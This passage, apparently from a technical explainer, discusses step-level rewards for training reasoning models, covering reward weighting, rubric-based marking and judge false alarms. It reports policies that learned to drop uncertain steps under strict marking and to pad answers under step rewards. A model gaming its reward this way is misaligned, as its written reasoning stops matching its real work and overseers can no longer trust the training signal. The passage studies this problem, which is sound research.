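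With 90% of the reward for steps and 10% for the answer, the unusual but correct chain gets 0.40 and the wrong-operator chain gets 0.60. The correct chain scores higher only if steps make up less than 75% of the reward. A hard gate corrects this ranking, but the unusual solution would still score lower than one that follows the reference.

Marking schemes that allow for several methods reduce the problem. Mang and colleagues told Gemini to write schemes that suit any valid approach, though they warn that a fixed reward model may undervalue new kinds of sound reasoning as the policy improves. Xie, Zhao and colleagues likewise acknowledge that their schemes may leave out some methods, because they all come from one model that rarely uses those methods.

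Strict marking can also reward a policy for leaving out steps. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 2% of sound steps. A correct chain with 5 steps then has a 10% chance of a false alarm, while one with 20 steps has a 33% chance. *FAPO* reports that when the reward was the share of steps before the first detected error, the policy learned to write only the steps it was confident about. Accuracy improved at first and then stalled.

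An answer check doesn't prevent this, since a response of just "56" passes it and contains no false step. The reward also has to require the important steps, as the marking schemes do. But rewarding steps can encourage padding, as Gao and colleagues' runs showed. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) reports trying many kinds of step-level reward, including rules and language-model judges, on algebra and logic problems. None helped at any of three model sizes, and a design that seemed plausible for one task did not suit the other.

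Developers can also make the judge more cautious about reporting errors. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tells its verifier to look for specific errors that change the answer, to ignore style and incomplete rigour, and to accept a solution when in doubt. These instructions should prevent false alarms about unsimplified fractions. They are less clear about the chain with cancelling slips, where either slip alone would change the answer but both together do not.
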